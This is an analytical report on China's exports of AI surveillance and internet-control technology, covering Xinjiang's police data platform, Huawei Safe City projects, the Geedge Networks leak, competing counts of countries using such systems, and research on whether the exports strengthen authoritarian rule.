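# China's AI Surveillance Exports and the Debate over "Digital Authoritarianism"

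## What Chinese companies sell to foreign police, and how it relates to Xinjiang

Hikvision, Huawei and other Chinese companies have sold cameras, facial recognition and police command centres to governments in dozens of countries. Some of these companies also equipped the police of Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where the authorities have detained Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities on a mass scale. Many Western officials and researchers concluded from these two facts that China was exporting a way of ruling, which they named "digital authoritarianism". Others answered that foreign governments were buying police equipment for their own reasons.

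Much of the dispute concerns AI surveillance, in which a state monitors people with software that recognises, matches or predicts. Cameras that only record do not count. Much of the dispute also depends on how closely the exported products resemble the systems police use in Xinjiang.

### The police system in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the police data system that combines records on Xinjiang's residents and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) gives the most detailed account of it. The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered it. The team did not log in and had no access to the central computers, so the report has stronger evidence about what the app told officers to do than about what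 the central system did.

The platform first collects images from street cameras, some with facial recognition, and readings from "wifi sniffers", devices that pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also takes in data from checkpoints and from visitor registers at the gates of schools and housing compounds, along with records of parcel deliveries, electricity use and petrol stations. People collect much of the data by hand. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit households regularly, and the app gives such officials forms with fields for height, blood type, car colour, religious status and activities abroad. The platform links all of this to the person's national identity number.

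The system then flags irregularities, such as someone using a phone registered to another person, using more electricity than normal, or leaving their registered district without permission. The app also lists 36 "person types" for special attention, including people who have returned from abroad, people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm" and people who seldom use their front door. It separately lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

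The IJOP is cruder than the official publicity suggested. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system appeared to run on plain conditional rules, such as flagging a driver for investigation if the car is registered to someone else. The organization could not tell how far the central platform used more advanced analysis. The app does use facial recognition software, a product called Face++, to check a face against an identity photo, so the IJOP is AI surveillance in the sense given above.

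When the platform flags someone, it sends an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. The officer questions the person or the family, sometimes searches their phones, and fills in a form that includes a judgement on whether the person seems suspicious. The app scores officers on how they complete these tasks. Checkpoints also receive warnings about people to stop.

In the last step, officials use the lists that the system produces to decide whom to detain. They send some people on the lists to prison or to "political education" camps, and forbid others to leave their home district or their house. Credible estimates put the number of people held in the camps by 2019 at up to a million. One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He said that it had come with the phone, and police asked for a receipt, which she sent. Shortly afterwards, she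 said, the authorities took him to a camp.

In October 2019 the United States added 20 Xinjiang police bodies and eight Chinese companies, including Hikvision but not Huawei, to its Entity List, which meant that exporters needed a licence to send them American goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) that it listed the police bodies for taking part in repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, and the companies for enabling it.

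Authorities in Xinjiang continued to buy surveillance technology. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), written for the Washington research group C4ADS, compiles government purchasing records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The collection contains 346,298 records, including 112,077 from Xinjiang dated September 2020 to April 2025 (Tatlow and Feng, 2026, *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*). To find surveillance contracts, C4ADS searched for 165 Chinese terms such as "facial recognition" and "big data" and flagged any record that contained at least two, because one term alone might appear in an order for school computers. The search flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang (Introvigne, 2026, *The Paper Trail of Repression*). A local firm, Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology, had the most, with 14, and the Xinjiang branch of the phone company China Mobile had ten.

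Kondi concludes that police bureaus are the primary buyers of surveillance equipment across the four regions. In Xinjiang, however, a police bureau appears as the buyer in only 55 of the 368 flagged contracts, or about 15 per cent. The true share could be a good deal higher, because the most sensitive purchases may never appear on a public website. The findings on manufacturers are firmer. Hikvision and Uniview, both under American sanctions, remain major makers of the equipment, which mostly reaches the police through Chinese distributors. American export controls affect the industry less because it can get most of its parts in China.

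### The parts of a Safe City

The debate over exports usually centres on Safe City systems. Safe City is Huawei's name for its export package, but people now use it for any police system that connects cameras, databases and analysis software in a command centre. Chinese police were using the phrase well before the IJOP existed. Shenzhen, the southern city where Huawei is based, began installing cameras in large numbers under a Safe City initiative in 2006 and had installed 1.34 million by 2017, according to a Chinese trade report that Human Rights Watch cites.

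When a stolen car passes a roadside camera, a fibre or wireless network carries the picture to a server. Recognition software reads the number plate or, if the camera is suitable and the view is clear, measures a face. The software must then compare the plate or face with databases of vehicle registrations, identity photos and wanted people. If it finds a match, an alert appears on a screen in the command centre, and a dispatcher radios the nearest patrol. The supplier trains the police to run the system and often maintains it afterwards. A poorer government may need a loan to pay for it.

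Without recognition software and databases, a police surveillance system is closed-circuit television with a good control room, so counting cameras is a poor way to measure AI surveillance. The databases matter most for the comparison with Xinjiang because they determine whom the system can look for. The same cameras can be connected to a list of stolen cars or to a file on every household.

Hikvision mostly sells components, chiefly cameras and recorders, which distributors or installers build into larger systems, so it may never deal with the final user. Huawei assembles whole systems. It supplies the network and the command centre, brings in other firms' products where it needs them, and is responsible to the government for the result. A Hikvision camera on a foreign street is therefore weak evidence of a relationship between the company and the local police, whereas a Huawei command centre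 is strong evidence of one.

Huawei says its system in Nairobi has 1,800 cameras and connects 195 police stations to a command centre. A Chinese loan helped to pay for it. Shenzhen, with roughly three times as many people, had more than 700 times as many cameras. In Kenya, connecting the stations was probably a bigger change than adding cameras. Stations that had relied on their own radios and paper files could now receive the same pictures and orders from one room, which is as useful for policing a demonstration as for responding to a traffic accident. But these figures come from the vendor and describe only hardware. To understand what Kenya bought, it would be far more useful to know how many cameras feed recognition software, which lists the software compares faces against, and how many arrests follow from a match.

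A Chinese loan can also determine who builds the system. The Export-Import Bank of China, a state bank that lends to support Chinese exports, financed the Safe City project in Mauritius on the condition that the contractor be Chinese, and Huawei got the work. A Japanese or French supplier cannot win a contract on those terms, however good its offer, so some of China's share of this market is a result of Chinese credit. The condition applies only to the choice of contractor, and the police still decide whom to watch.

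### Three meanings of "Xinjiang-style"

Writers often describe such exports as Xinjiang-style or something similar, as in the title of Franco (2026), *Beijing’s Uyghur Surveillance Model Is Being Exported to Afghanistan*. Such a description can mean any of three things. The foreign police may have products that the police in Xinjiang also use. They may have a system designed like the IJOP, which gathers and combines records on the whole population and picks out suspects. Or they may use a system for the same purpose as in Xinjiang, where it was used for the mass detention of people who had committed no crime.

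It is easy to show that a foreign buyer has the **same equipment** that is used in Xinjiang, but this proves little. One Hikvision camera model used in Xinjiang has also been on sale online in the United States. An American shopkeeper who bought one got only the camera, without the identity database, the list of person types, or the officers who receive missions on their phones. The 2019 sanctions did not prohibit such sales, because the Entity List restricts exports to Hikvision, not purchases from it.

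If sharing equipment with Xinjiang were enough to make a system "Xinjiang-style", the label would also apply to many laboratories and server rooms in the West. The American company Thermo Fisher sold the Xinjiang police some of their DNA sequencers, and announced only in February 2019 that it would stop. C4ADS (2026) found that Xinjiang government documents from 2024 and 2025 refer to American and Taiwanese technology in data centre projects.

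The charge that exported systems have the **same design** as Xinjiang's is more serious and harder to prove. Every Safe City broadly resembles the IJOP, in that sensors feed a central platform and officers are sent out in response, but this outline is not peculiar to Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch reports that the region's systems share their basic design with those that police were building all over China, and that in 2003 the Chinese police ministry began to adopt "intelligence-led policing", which British police had pioneered in the 1990s. Kondi describes Tibet as the prototype and Xinjiang as the place where the authorities scaled it up.

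The IJOP is distinctive because it holds records on everybody, draws on sources ranging from parcels to electricity meters, and treats lawful behaviour as grounds for a visit. Showing that a foreign Safe City has the same design would require evidence of similarly broad files and similar rules, which Huawei's figures for Nairobi do not provide.

Putting exported systems to the **same use** as in Xinjiang requires more than a company can supply. Xinjiang's police data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), worked as it did because officials visited people's homes, camps held the people on its lists, and no independent court could release them. A government can seriously misuse a Safe City system without any of that, and reporters have described officials in Uganda and Zambia spying on political opponents with the help of Huawei employees. That is repression, but it targets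 selected opponents and falls far short of interning an ethnic group.

Training foreign police comes closer than selling them hardware to exporting how surveillance technology is used, because it teaches methods. Tibet Watch's *A Long Shadow* reports that Meiya Pico, a digital forensics company and one of the eight that Washington listed in 2019, has equipped police in Lhasa, the Tibetan capital, with techniques for breaking into devices remotely, and that it also trains foreign police forces. Establishing what those forces do with the skills requires separate evidence from each country.

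### Geedge Networks

The best evidence that a Chinese company has sold abroad something it also built for Xinjiang concerns internet controls rather than cameras. Geedge Networks is a private company founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, known as the "father of the Great Firewall", China's national internet filtering system. *Geedge & MESA Leak* (Wu, 2025) records that about 600 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages from Geedge and a partner laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences became public on 11 September 2025. By then, a group of journalists and rights organisations had spent most of a year studying more than 100,000 of the documents. One member of the group, the research organisation InterSecLab, found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country it could not identify, as well as work on similar systems in Xinjiang.

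Geedge's equipment sits in internet providers' data centres. It performs deep packet inspection, examining the data passing through as well as the address on it, so it can recognise and block messaging apps and tools for getting round censorship. It can also slow or cut off the internet in a chosen region and track individual mobile subscribers. In Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, the company helped the junta block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). In Pakistan, Geedge replaced the Canadian company Sandvine in 2023 and built on the hardware Sandvine had left behind.

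The Xinjiang work began in 2022 and involved a product named Cyber Narrator, which maps a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups and the apps and websites they use. Operators can also set alerts for when a named person enters a certain area, changes a SIM card, phones abroad or opens a foreign social media app. These behaviours are similar to those on the IJOP's lists. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) reports that technologists at a July 2024 meeting in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, discussed how to stop residents bypassing the Great Firewall, a task the minutes describe as part of the fight against terrorism.

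Geedge clearly meets the same-equipment test, if software counts as equipment. American academics have since found that its products share source code with the Great Firewall, China's national censorship system (Cimpanu, 2026, *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*). Lantern, which makes anti-censorship software, found a link to Xinjiang in particular when it went through the leaked code. The code for Cyber Narrator's user interface has one branch, or separately maintained version, for Xinjiang and another for Myanmar.

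Two branches of one program are good evidence of a shared design, better than any available for a Safe City. However, the design is for an internet-monitoring product, not the IJOP, and a branch does not show which functions the customer in Myanmar switched on. The timing is also evidence against the idea that Geedge invented the tool in Xinjiang and then sold it abroad, because an employee handbook cited by Lantern dates Cyber Narrator's launch to April 2021, before the Xinjiang project started. Xinjiang seems more like a demanding early customer, where the company could test the product on the population and extend it. The Globe and Mail suggests that capabilities from Xinjiang may soon reach Geedge's foreign clients, which is plausible given the company's history but still a prediction.

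Client governments use the technology differently. Myanmar's junta cut communications while it was killing civilians, and Ethiopia's government used the system to detect and respond to unrest. Both are political repression, but neither involved sorting an entire ethnic group for internment.

Most of this is not AI surveillance. Blocking an app or shutting down a region's internet controls traffic but doesn't identify anyone. Cyber Narrator is closer, because it matches scattered traces to one person and detects patterns such as unusual gatherings. Its reported functions are equally consistent with a trained model or fixed rules, and the IJOP shows that fixed rules can be enough for extensive police surveillance.

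## How many countries use AI surveillance, and how much of it is Chinese

AI surveillance is hard to count because outsiders can rarely tell how much AI a police system contains, as with Cyber Narrator. Many governments and companies conceal what they have, while other companies advertise more than they have installed. Published worldwide totals differ largely because researchers made different decisions about which products to count and how much proof to require.

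Steven Feldstein made the best-known attempt to answer these questions with the AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index, published in September 2019. He was then a fellow of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, and had worked on human rights at the US State Department until 2017. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2019) reported that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI surveillance and that Chinese companies had supplied it in 63 countries.

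### How Feldstein compiled the index

Feldstein researched each country using publicly available news reports, company documents, academic articles and papers from campaign groups, in English and other languages. He ranked these sources in three tiers, with major international papers such as the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* at the top, the main national news outlets second, and blogs and other web articles at the bottom. He used the bottom tier only when several other sources agreed. Most of the material dated from 2017 to 2019. One full-time researcher did the work, with help from volunteers.

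He looked for three types of system: smart city or Safe City platforms linked to public security, facial recognition, and "smart policing", meaning software that analyses arrest records, social media and other data to find suspects or predict crime. He left out cloud computing and automated passport gates, which he classed as "enabling" technologies.

Each entry in Feldstein's index is a yes or a no. In 2017 Huawei gave the northern French town of Valenciennes a showcase system with a command centre and software to detect unusual crowd movements. A system like that is enough for a yes, the same entry that China gets for its national network. Feldstein chose not to score countries because he thought too little was known about most of them to do so without adding his own bias. The entries also don't record whether the surveillance is lawful.

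Feldstein also left out countries where the evidence was only circumstantial, such as Angola, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Hungary, Peru, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Turkmenistan. Counting hidden systems would raise the total above 75, while removing exaggerated ones would lower it. In Thailand, for example, Somkiat Tangkitvanich, who runs a research institute there, told Feldstein that a minister had boasted of a smart city in Phuket that would track tourists by wristband, but the project turned out to be free Wi-Fi.

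Of the three types, facial recognition most clearly fits the definition of AI surveillance, and Feldstein found it in 64 of his 75 countries. At most 11 countries therefore qualify only because they have a Safe City platform or smart policing, and either of these might not include software that recognises, matches or predicts anything.

### What he found in 2019

Feldstein found Safe City or smart city platforms in 56 countries and smart policing in 52 (53 elsewhere in the paper). Huawei supplied at least 50 countries. The largest non-Chinese supplier, Japan's NEC, supplied 14. American companies supplied 32, led by IBM with 11 and Palantir, a data analysis company, with nine.

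The figure of 63 countries with Chinese suppliers is slightly too high as a measure of exports, because the index table includes China itself and Hong Kong in that total. Without them, there are 61 foreign customers. The figure isn't a market share either, because a country can have several suppliers. Saudi Arabia, for example, was buying Safe City systems from Huawei, facial recognition cameras from NEC and mass surveillance systems from the British arms company BAE. With 63 countries using Chinese suppliers and 32 using American ones, at least 20 of the 75 countries must have had both.

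Feldstein's most quoted finding was that 51 per cent of advanced democracies had AI surveillance, against 37 per cent of closed autocracies, where rulers face no real elections. The figure was 41 per cent for both groups in between, electoral autocracies and flawed democracies. He concluded that regime type is "a poor predictor" of which countries will adopt the technology. Military spending was a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest spenders had AI surveillance.

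His conclusion is sound, but the 14-point gap between advanced democracies and closed autocracies is weak evidence. The table lists ten closed autocracies with AI surveillance. If those ten are 37 per cent of all closed autocracies, there are about 27 in total. The gap would disappear if four more had systems that newspapers hadn't reported, and newspapers are least likely to report such systems in closed autocracies. The military figure is also weak evidence, because countries with big defence budgets tend to be large or rich, and such countries buy more of most technologies.

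### The 36 Belt and Road countries

The Belt and Road Initiative is China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad. If Beijing were using it to spread surveillance, its members should have more Chinese surveillance systems than other countries. Feldstein writes in his summary that 36 members have AI surveillance from Chinese companies, but in the body of the paper he writes that 36 of the 86 members have significant AI surveillance from any supplier.

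The difference looks like a slip of wording, but it changes the comparison with the other 90 countries:

| What the 36 are | Belt and Road (86 countries) | All others (90 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with Chinese systems | 36, or 42% | 27, or 30% |
| Countries with any AI surveillance | 36, or 42% | 39, or 43% |

If the paper's summary is right, members were clearly more likely than other countries to have Chinese systems, but if the body is right, membership made no difference to whether a country had any AI surveillance.

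The index table fits the summary better than the body of the paper. It contains 308 ticks in six columns: Belt and Road membership, the three types of system, Chinese technology and American technology. Feldstein's totals for the last five columns account for 267 or 268 of these, depending on which figure for smart policing he meant. The remaining 40 or 41 ticks represent Belt and Road members with AI surveillance, which is too many to match the wording in the body of the paper.

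On these numbers, about 47 per cent of members had some form of AI surveillance, compared with 38 or 39 per cent of other countries. Membership made less difference to the choice of supplier. Among countries with AI surveillance, about nine in ten members and nearly eight in ten non-members used a Chinese company. Loans may explain some of that difference. Feldstein names Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as countries that might not have got the technology without cheap Chinese credit.

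### From 18 countries to 47

Freedom House (2018), an American organisation that rates political freedom, surveyed internet freedom in 65 countries and listed 18 with AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies. Feldstein reported that the number among the same 65 had risen to 47 a year later.

The table doesn't support the figure of 47. It has 47 rows with a Freedom House rating, but five of those countries (Canada, Colombia, Georgia, Lebanon and South Korea) have no Chinese company listed. Feldstein seems to have counted every surveyed country with AI surveillance from any supplier. Removing those five leaves 42, including China. Freedom House didn't list China as its own customer, so the comparable number is 41.

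The difference between 18 and 41 does not necessarily show a very fast rise, because the two counts covered different technologies and periods. Freedom House listed "intelligent monitoring systems and facial recognition technology" and considered events from January 2017 until its report came out in late 2018. Feldstein added smart policing and accepted some sources from as early as 2012. He also applied a different standard of proof, rejecting Azerbaijan and Sri Lanka, both among Freedom House's 18, for lack of verifiable data.

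Feldstein added the other 25 countries. One is France, for which he cites a 2016 partnership between Marseille and the Chinese company ZTE and the 2017 gift to Valenciennes. Freedom House could have found both. Some of the other additions may reflect new sales, such as Uganda, whose $126 million purchase of a Huawei facial recognition system Reuters reported in August 2019. Dividing the 25 precisely would require dating every contract, but a wider search probably explains more of the rise than a year of new sales does.

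### IPVM's objections

IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, went through Feldstein's sources in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* and found that his index includes ordinary cameras and misses a great deal of real AI.

It was easy to show that Feldstein had counted ordinary cameras. He listed the camera maker Axis partly because of company case studies from 2009 about simple network cameras in China and South Korea. His evidence for Pelco was an article about a press release and a market report that only mentioned the company. For Canada, one source described sensors for leaking water pipes in Markham, and another described shopping malls that were trying out facial recognition.

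Feldstein accepted much of this. He corrected the Axis entries and removed the malls because a private developer ran them. He explained that he had never counted Markham because he had listed it as an example of a smart city without surveillance, and he changed the label to make that clear.

These corrections affect the list of companies more than the total of 75 countries. Argentina, China and South Korea would still be counted without Axis, because the table lists other suppliers for each. The count is more vulnerable to errors about the 18 countries where Huawei is the only company named, because a mistake about a single company's project could remove a country from the total.

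IPVM also argued that Feldstein had badly understated Hikvision's reach. He found the company in 15 countries, only one more than NEC, although Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its range and was selling it in virtually every country. In 2018 it had toured 71 European cities to promote its AI products. Feldstein replied that he was interested in governments using the technology at scale. A few cameras in a police department reveal little, he wrote, whereas 1,000 facial recognition cameras wired to a command centre are "a much different story". His focus on governments is a good reason to leave out shops, but the index sets no minimum size, so a reader can't tell whether a tick means a few police cameras or a large network.

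IPVM also complained that ranking companies by the number of countries they appear in favours those that publicise their work. Huawei and IBM had documented their city projects better than their competitors. IBM had cancelled its video analytics programme in the spring of 2019. SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company then worth $7 billion, appears in the index only under Mongolia. Feldstein agreed that naming the right companies was difficult, but he didn't want to drop the companies from the index.

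Huawei's large lead over Hikvision therefore comes partly from Huawei's marketing. But if IPVM is right about Hikvision, Feldstein understated China's place in the market as a whole.

### The 2022 update

The *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) raised the total to 97 of 179 countries. Feldstein added a fourth category, social media surveillance, in which software monitors large numbers of online posts, and found it in 38 countries. He also stated explicitly that the index excludes private premises such as malls.

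The new category makes the two totals hard to compare, but the older categories grew as well. Facial recognition went from 64 countries to 78 and smart policing from 52 to 69. The share of countries using facial recognition rose from 36 to 44 per cent, a smaller rise than the one from 43 to 54 per cent in the headline totals. Even that smaller rise may partly reflect better searching. The update also draws on sources going back to 2012, so it can include systems that the police have since abandoned.

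Feldstein's essay *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* counts 52 democracies among the 97 countries with AI surveillance, and puts the number of countries using Chinese surveillance technology at over eighty. He found AI surveillance in 44 of 67 "swing states" (weak democracies or regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features), or 66 per cent, against 47 per cent of all other countries. Regime type may therefore predict adoption somewhat better than he thought in 2019, with the highest rate in the middle of the scale rather than at the autocratic end. The evidence is suggestive at best, since he chose the swing states partly by his own judgement.

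According to the essay, Hikvision and Dahua, another Chinese company, made nearly 40 per cent of the world's surveillance cameras. That figure comes closer to a market share, but it covers all cameras, with or without AI.

### Why other counts differ

*Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted Huawei's agreements directly and found 73 in 52 countries. These could be signed contracts or memoranda of understanding, with national governments, single cities or private property developers, and could cover cameras without any AI. The 52 countries are close to Feldstein's 50 for Huawei, but this is weak confirmation because CSIS used his index as one of its sources.

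CSIS seems to contradict Feldstein about regimes, because it found that 71 per cent of Huawei's agreements were in countries rated only partly free or not free. But more than half of the world's countries fall into those two groups, so the tilt is smaller than it sounds. Feldstein also counted countries with AI surveillance from any supplier, so an American or Japanese system in a rich democracy counts in his figures but not in those of CSIS. Income predicted Huawei's agreements about as well as freedom did, with 71 per cent of them in middle-income countries.

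In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), the political scientist Sheena Greitens found Chinese police platforms in at least 80 countries, a higher count than Feldstein's despite a stricter test. She counted only projects with software that combined and analysed data for a command centre, so a city that had only bought Hikvision cameras didn't qualify. But her team included every Chinese company, searched in four languages and went back to 2008. Like Feldstein, she found little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its use of these systems.

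Huawei gives the largest figure. It said in its 2018 annual report that its Safe City products were in more than 700 cities across over 100 countries. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute collected other Huawei figures for the same year, which showed smart city technology in 230 cities and 90 countries. A Safe City is usually one part of a smart city, so the number of Safe Cities should be smaller, but it is three times as large. Huawei must have been using the terms loosely or counting any customer that had bought any component. Greitens suggests that the true number is somewhere between the company's figure and the researchers' lower ones, but that would follow only if they were all counting the same thing.

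| Who counted | What qualified | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | Chinese AI monitoring or facial recognition, in 65 countries | January 2017 to late 2018 | 18 countries |
| Feldstein | Chinese systems of three types | Mostly 2017 to 2019 | 63 countries, including China |
| CSIS | Huawei Safe City agreements, including memoranda | Sources to September 2019 | 73 agreements in 52 countries |
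| Greitens | Police data platforms from any Chinese company | 2008 to 2019 | At least 80 countries |
| Huawei | Cities that its Safe City products "serve" | 2018 | Over 700 cities in more than 100 countries |

None of these totals measures money or the number of people under surveillance. Economists later used the index's sources to build a record of individual trade deals, and a team from the RAND Corporation and AidData, a university research lab, tracked the financing. *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China’s AI exports* (Solomon, 2023) describes 155 AI projects, worth nearly $4.5 billion, that Chinese state institutions financed in 51 low- and middle-income countries between 2000 and 2017. Only some of them involved surveillance. The team counted medical imaging as well as Safe Cities, and the early growth came mainly from data centres and fibre-optic cables, which Feldstein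 would have left out.

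## Whether the exports strengthen authoritarian rule

The charge that these exports strengthen authoritarian rule combines three claims: that autocracies are especially likely to buy surveillance technology from China, that they use it for repression, and that the repression is worse than it would otherwise have been. Counting the countries that have Chinese systems does not show whether the systems help authoritarian governments, because a government might use a Safe City system mostly to catch car thieves, or use it against protesters whom its police would have found anyway.

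### Who buys surveillance technology from China

The fullest record of sales is in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by Beraja, Kao and two other economists. They started with the roughly 1,300 sources behind the AIGS Index, only 313 of which described a trade deal. They then searched company websites, press coverage and a financial database listing 2,878 surveillance AI companies, and ended up with 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215.

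Not all of these deals involve AI surveillance by a state. The economists included sales to private firms, which often buy on a government's behalf, and one of their examples is a security system that Bosch supplied for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. But their main results hardly change when they look only at smart city deals.

The study compares mature democracies with autocracies and weak democracies, meaning countries that score below 7 on the Polity scale, which runs from -10 to 10. Because China might sell more of everything to autocracies, the study uses its exports of other advanced goods as a baseline. For example, if China sold robots to 90 per cent of the countries in each group, but surveillance AI to 40 per cent of the mature democracies and 62 per cent of the rest, the 22-point gap would be specific to surveillance AI. The regression makes this comparison across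 16 categories of goods, adjusting for the size of the buyer's economy and the buyer's distance from China.

The actual estimate for Chinese exports was 0.222, a tilt of about 22 percentage points towards autocracies and weak democracies. For American exports it was -0.015, which is close to zero. The Chinese estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of 2 to 42 points, but in a direct comparison the difference between the two exporters was statistically significant.

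Mature democracies in the sample imported more surveillance AI overall, with an average of 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. China was the only supplier that averaged more deals with autocracies and weak democracies, at 2.2 per country, compared with 1.6 for mature democracies.

One possible reason is that American companies avoid such buyers. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced restrictions on sales, starting in 2018. But China's exports already tilted toward these buyers in earlier deals, though the tilt was smaller and less certain.

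Chinese aid doesn't seem to explain the tilt either. Countries that received more of it were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, and adding aid to the regression left the tilt almost unchanged, at 0.218. However, Chinese loans helped to pay for Safe Cities in Mauritius and Kenya. When the economists tested direct financing separately, they found a small positive link that fell just short of statistical significance. Their results are good evidence against aid as the general explanation, but credit could still have decided particular sales.

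The timing of purchases is better evidence of motive. Beraja and colleagues found that an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to sign a Chinese surveillance deal in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. They found no such rise in mature democracies, in purchases from the United States or in purchases of other advanced goods, though imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern. In Cameroon, for example, the government announced a Huawei contract for 1,500 cameras and nine command centres in February 2017, during the crisis in the country's English-speaking regions.

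The measure of unrest is crude, however. It counts news reports of many kinds of conflict, including, in one of the paper's examples, Laotian police arresting activists who were planning a protest. Some years counted as years of unrest may therefore have been years of government crackdown instead.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025), a study of Huawei alone, found no tilt towards autocracies. It covered 153 projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth roughly $1.6 billion. The projects went disproportionately to countries that were populous, poor or already receiving Chinese aid. Once Carter and Carter had adjusted for these and similar factors, regime type made no difference to where the projects went.

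The two findings are compatible because the studies cover different goods. Communications made up about 90 per cent of the value of the Huawei projects, and the largest was a $300 million credit to Indonesia's state telephone company. Almost every government wants a better phone network, but governments vary more in how much they want a police command centre. The periods also differ, since more than half of the deals in the economists' study date from 2018 or later. The Huawei projects come from AidData's records of Chinese development finance, so it is unsurprising that they went to countries with a history of receiving aid.

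### What governments have done with the technology

The best-known case of misuse involves phone surveillance in Uganda and Zambia. *Huawei technicians helped Uganda, Zambia govt spy on political opponents* (Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin, *Wall Street Journal*, August 2019) reported that Huawei employees working with the two countries' cybersecurity forces had intercepted encrypted messages and used phone data to track opponents. The target in Uganda was Bobi Wine, a pop star who had become a leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. Police had put spyware on his phone and asked Huawei engineers, who shared an office with them, to help operate it. The targets in Zambia were bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site. Huawei's help enabled police to find and arrest them, according to DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019).

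Huawei called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and pointed to its code of conduct, according to ITWeb Africa's *Huawei rejects spying allegations in Africa*. Both governments also denied the story. Zambia's denial is harder to accept. In April 2019, its ruling party posted on Facebook that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked and arrested four bloggers, according to The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019). The post can't have been based on the *Journal*'s article, which appeared four months later, though the party may have been boasting to frighten other critics.

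The reporters found no evidence of spying on Beijing's behalf. The case did not involve AI surveillance either, because reading one man's messages does not require recognition software. If the account is right, the deciding factor was on-site help from the supplier's engineers.

Uganda's Huawei camera system has facial recognition. Ingrid Turinawe, an opposition leader, called it "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us" in BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). According to an account in the AI Incident Database, protests broke out in November 2020 after the authorities arrested two presidential candidates, and police confirmed that the cameras had helped them track down some of the more than 836 people they arrested. This is direct evidence of AI surveillance used against a political movement. But that total covers all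 the arrests, and far fewer may have begun with a face match.

In an earlier gift to Uganda, in 2015, the Chinese ambassador gave Museveni a Safe City platform with 20 cameras in Kampala. In its record of the gift, which Carter and Carter quote, AidData compares the platform to equipment that had improved "the efficiency of Uighur police" in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. The comparison supports the claim that the equipment was similar, but a 20-camera system is far more limited than the IJOP.

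The system Venezuela borrowed from China resembles Xinjiang's files on residents more than its cameras. ZTE supplied database servers and a mobile payment application for the "fatherland card", an identity card that records voting behaviour, party membership, social media use, personal finances and medical histories. Nicolás Maduro's government appears to have used the card to steer state benefits to loyal citizens and to monitor dissidents. One Venezuelan adviser recalled that "what we saw in China changed everything", and later faced an accusation of treason for objecting to the project.

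This is probably the clearest case of officials copying a Chinese idea of social control, and it requires no AI. A clerk with access to the database can see who has voted and who gets benefits. The published description of the card includes no software that recognises faces or predicts behaviour.

In Belgrade, the dispute was over whether police could use facial recognition at all. Huawei supplied the cameras, and CBS News' *Chinese facial recognition tech installed in nations vulnerable to abuse* reported that Chinese officers had also joined street patrols, officially to assist Chinese tourists. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, led a campaign against the system. In 2021 the government withdrew a draft police law that would have authorised biometric surveillance, and it withdrew another version in December 2022. The campaigners had blocked the legal authority to match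 faces, but the cameras were already on the streets by then.

Researchers have found political uses elsewhere in Africa. Wairagala Wakabi co-edited a study of 11 African countries that the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published in March 2026. In CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, he says that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe identify activists with facial recognition and keep monitoring them after protests end. He also says that Mozambique has reportedly put cameras in areas where the opposition is strong. The location of the cameras is weaker evidence of political use, because opposition parties often do best in cities, where any police force would install cameras first.

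### Whether repression gets worse

All these governments were harassing opponents before the equipment arrived, so the cases can't show how much difference it made. Beraja and colleagues compared changes in election quality across 46 autocracies and weak democracies from the mid-2000s to about 2020, using an index that covers factors such as harassment of the opposition, media bias and violence. Election quality fell more in countries that had imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest.

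The economists do not conclude that the imports caused the decline. A ruler who fears losing power may both buy cameras and rig the next election, which would then have been just as bad without the cameras. Imports from the United States during unrest were also associated with a decline of about the same size (-0.671 on the index, against -0.556 for China), though the American estimate is noisier and not quite statistically distinguishable from zero. The equipment's Chinese origin may therefore matter less than who buys it. Surveillance technology may do the damage whoever makes it, or governments that are already tightening control may buy from anyone who will sell.

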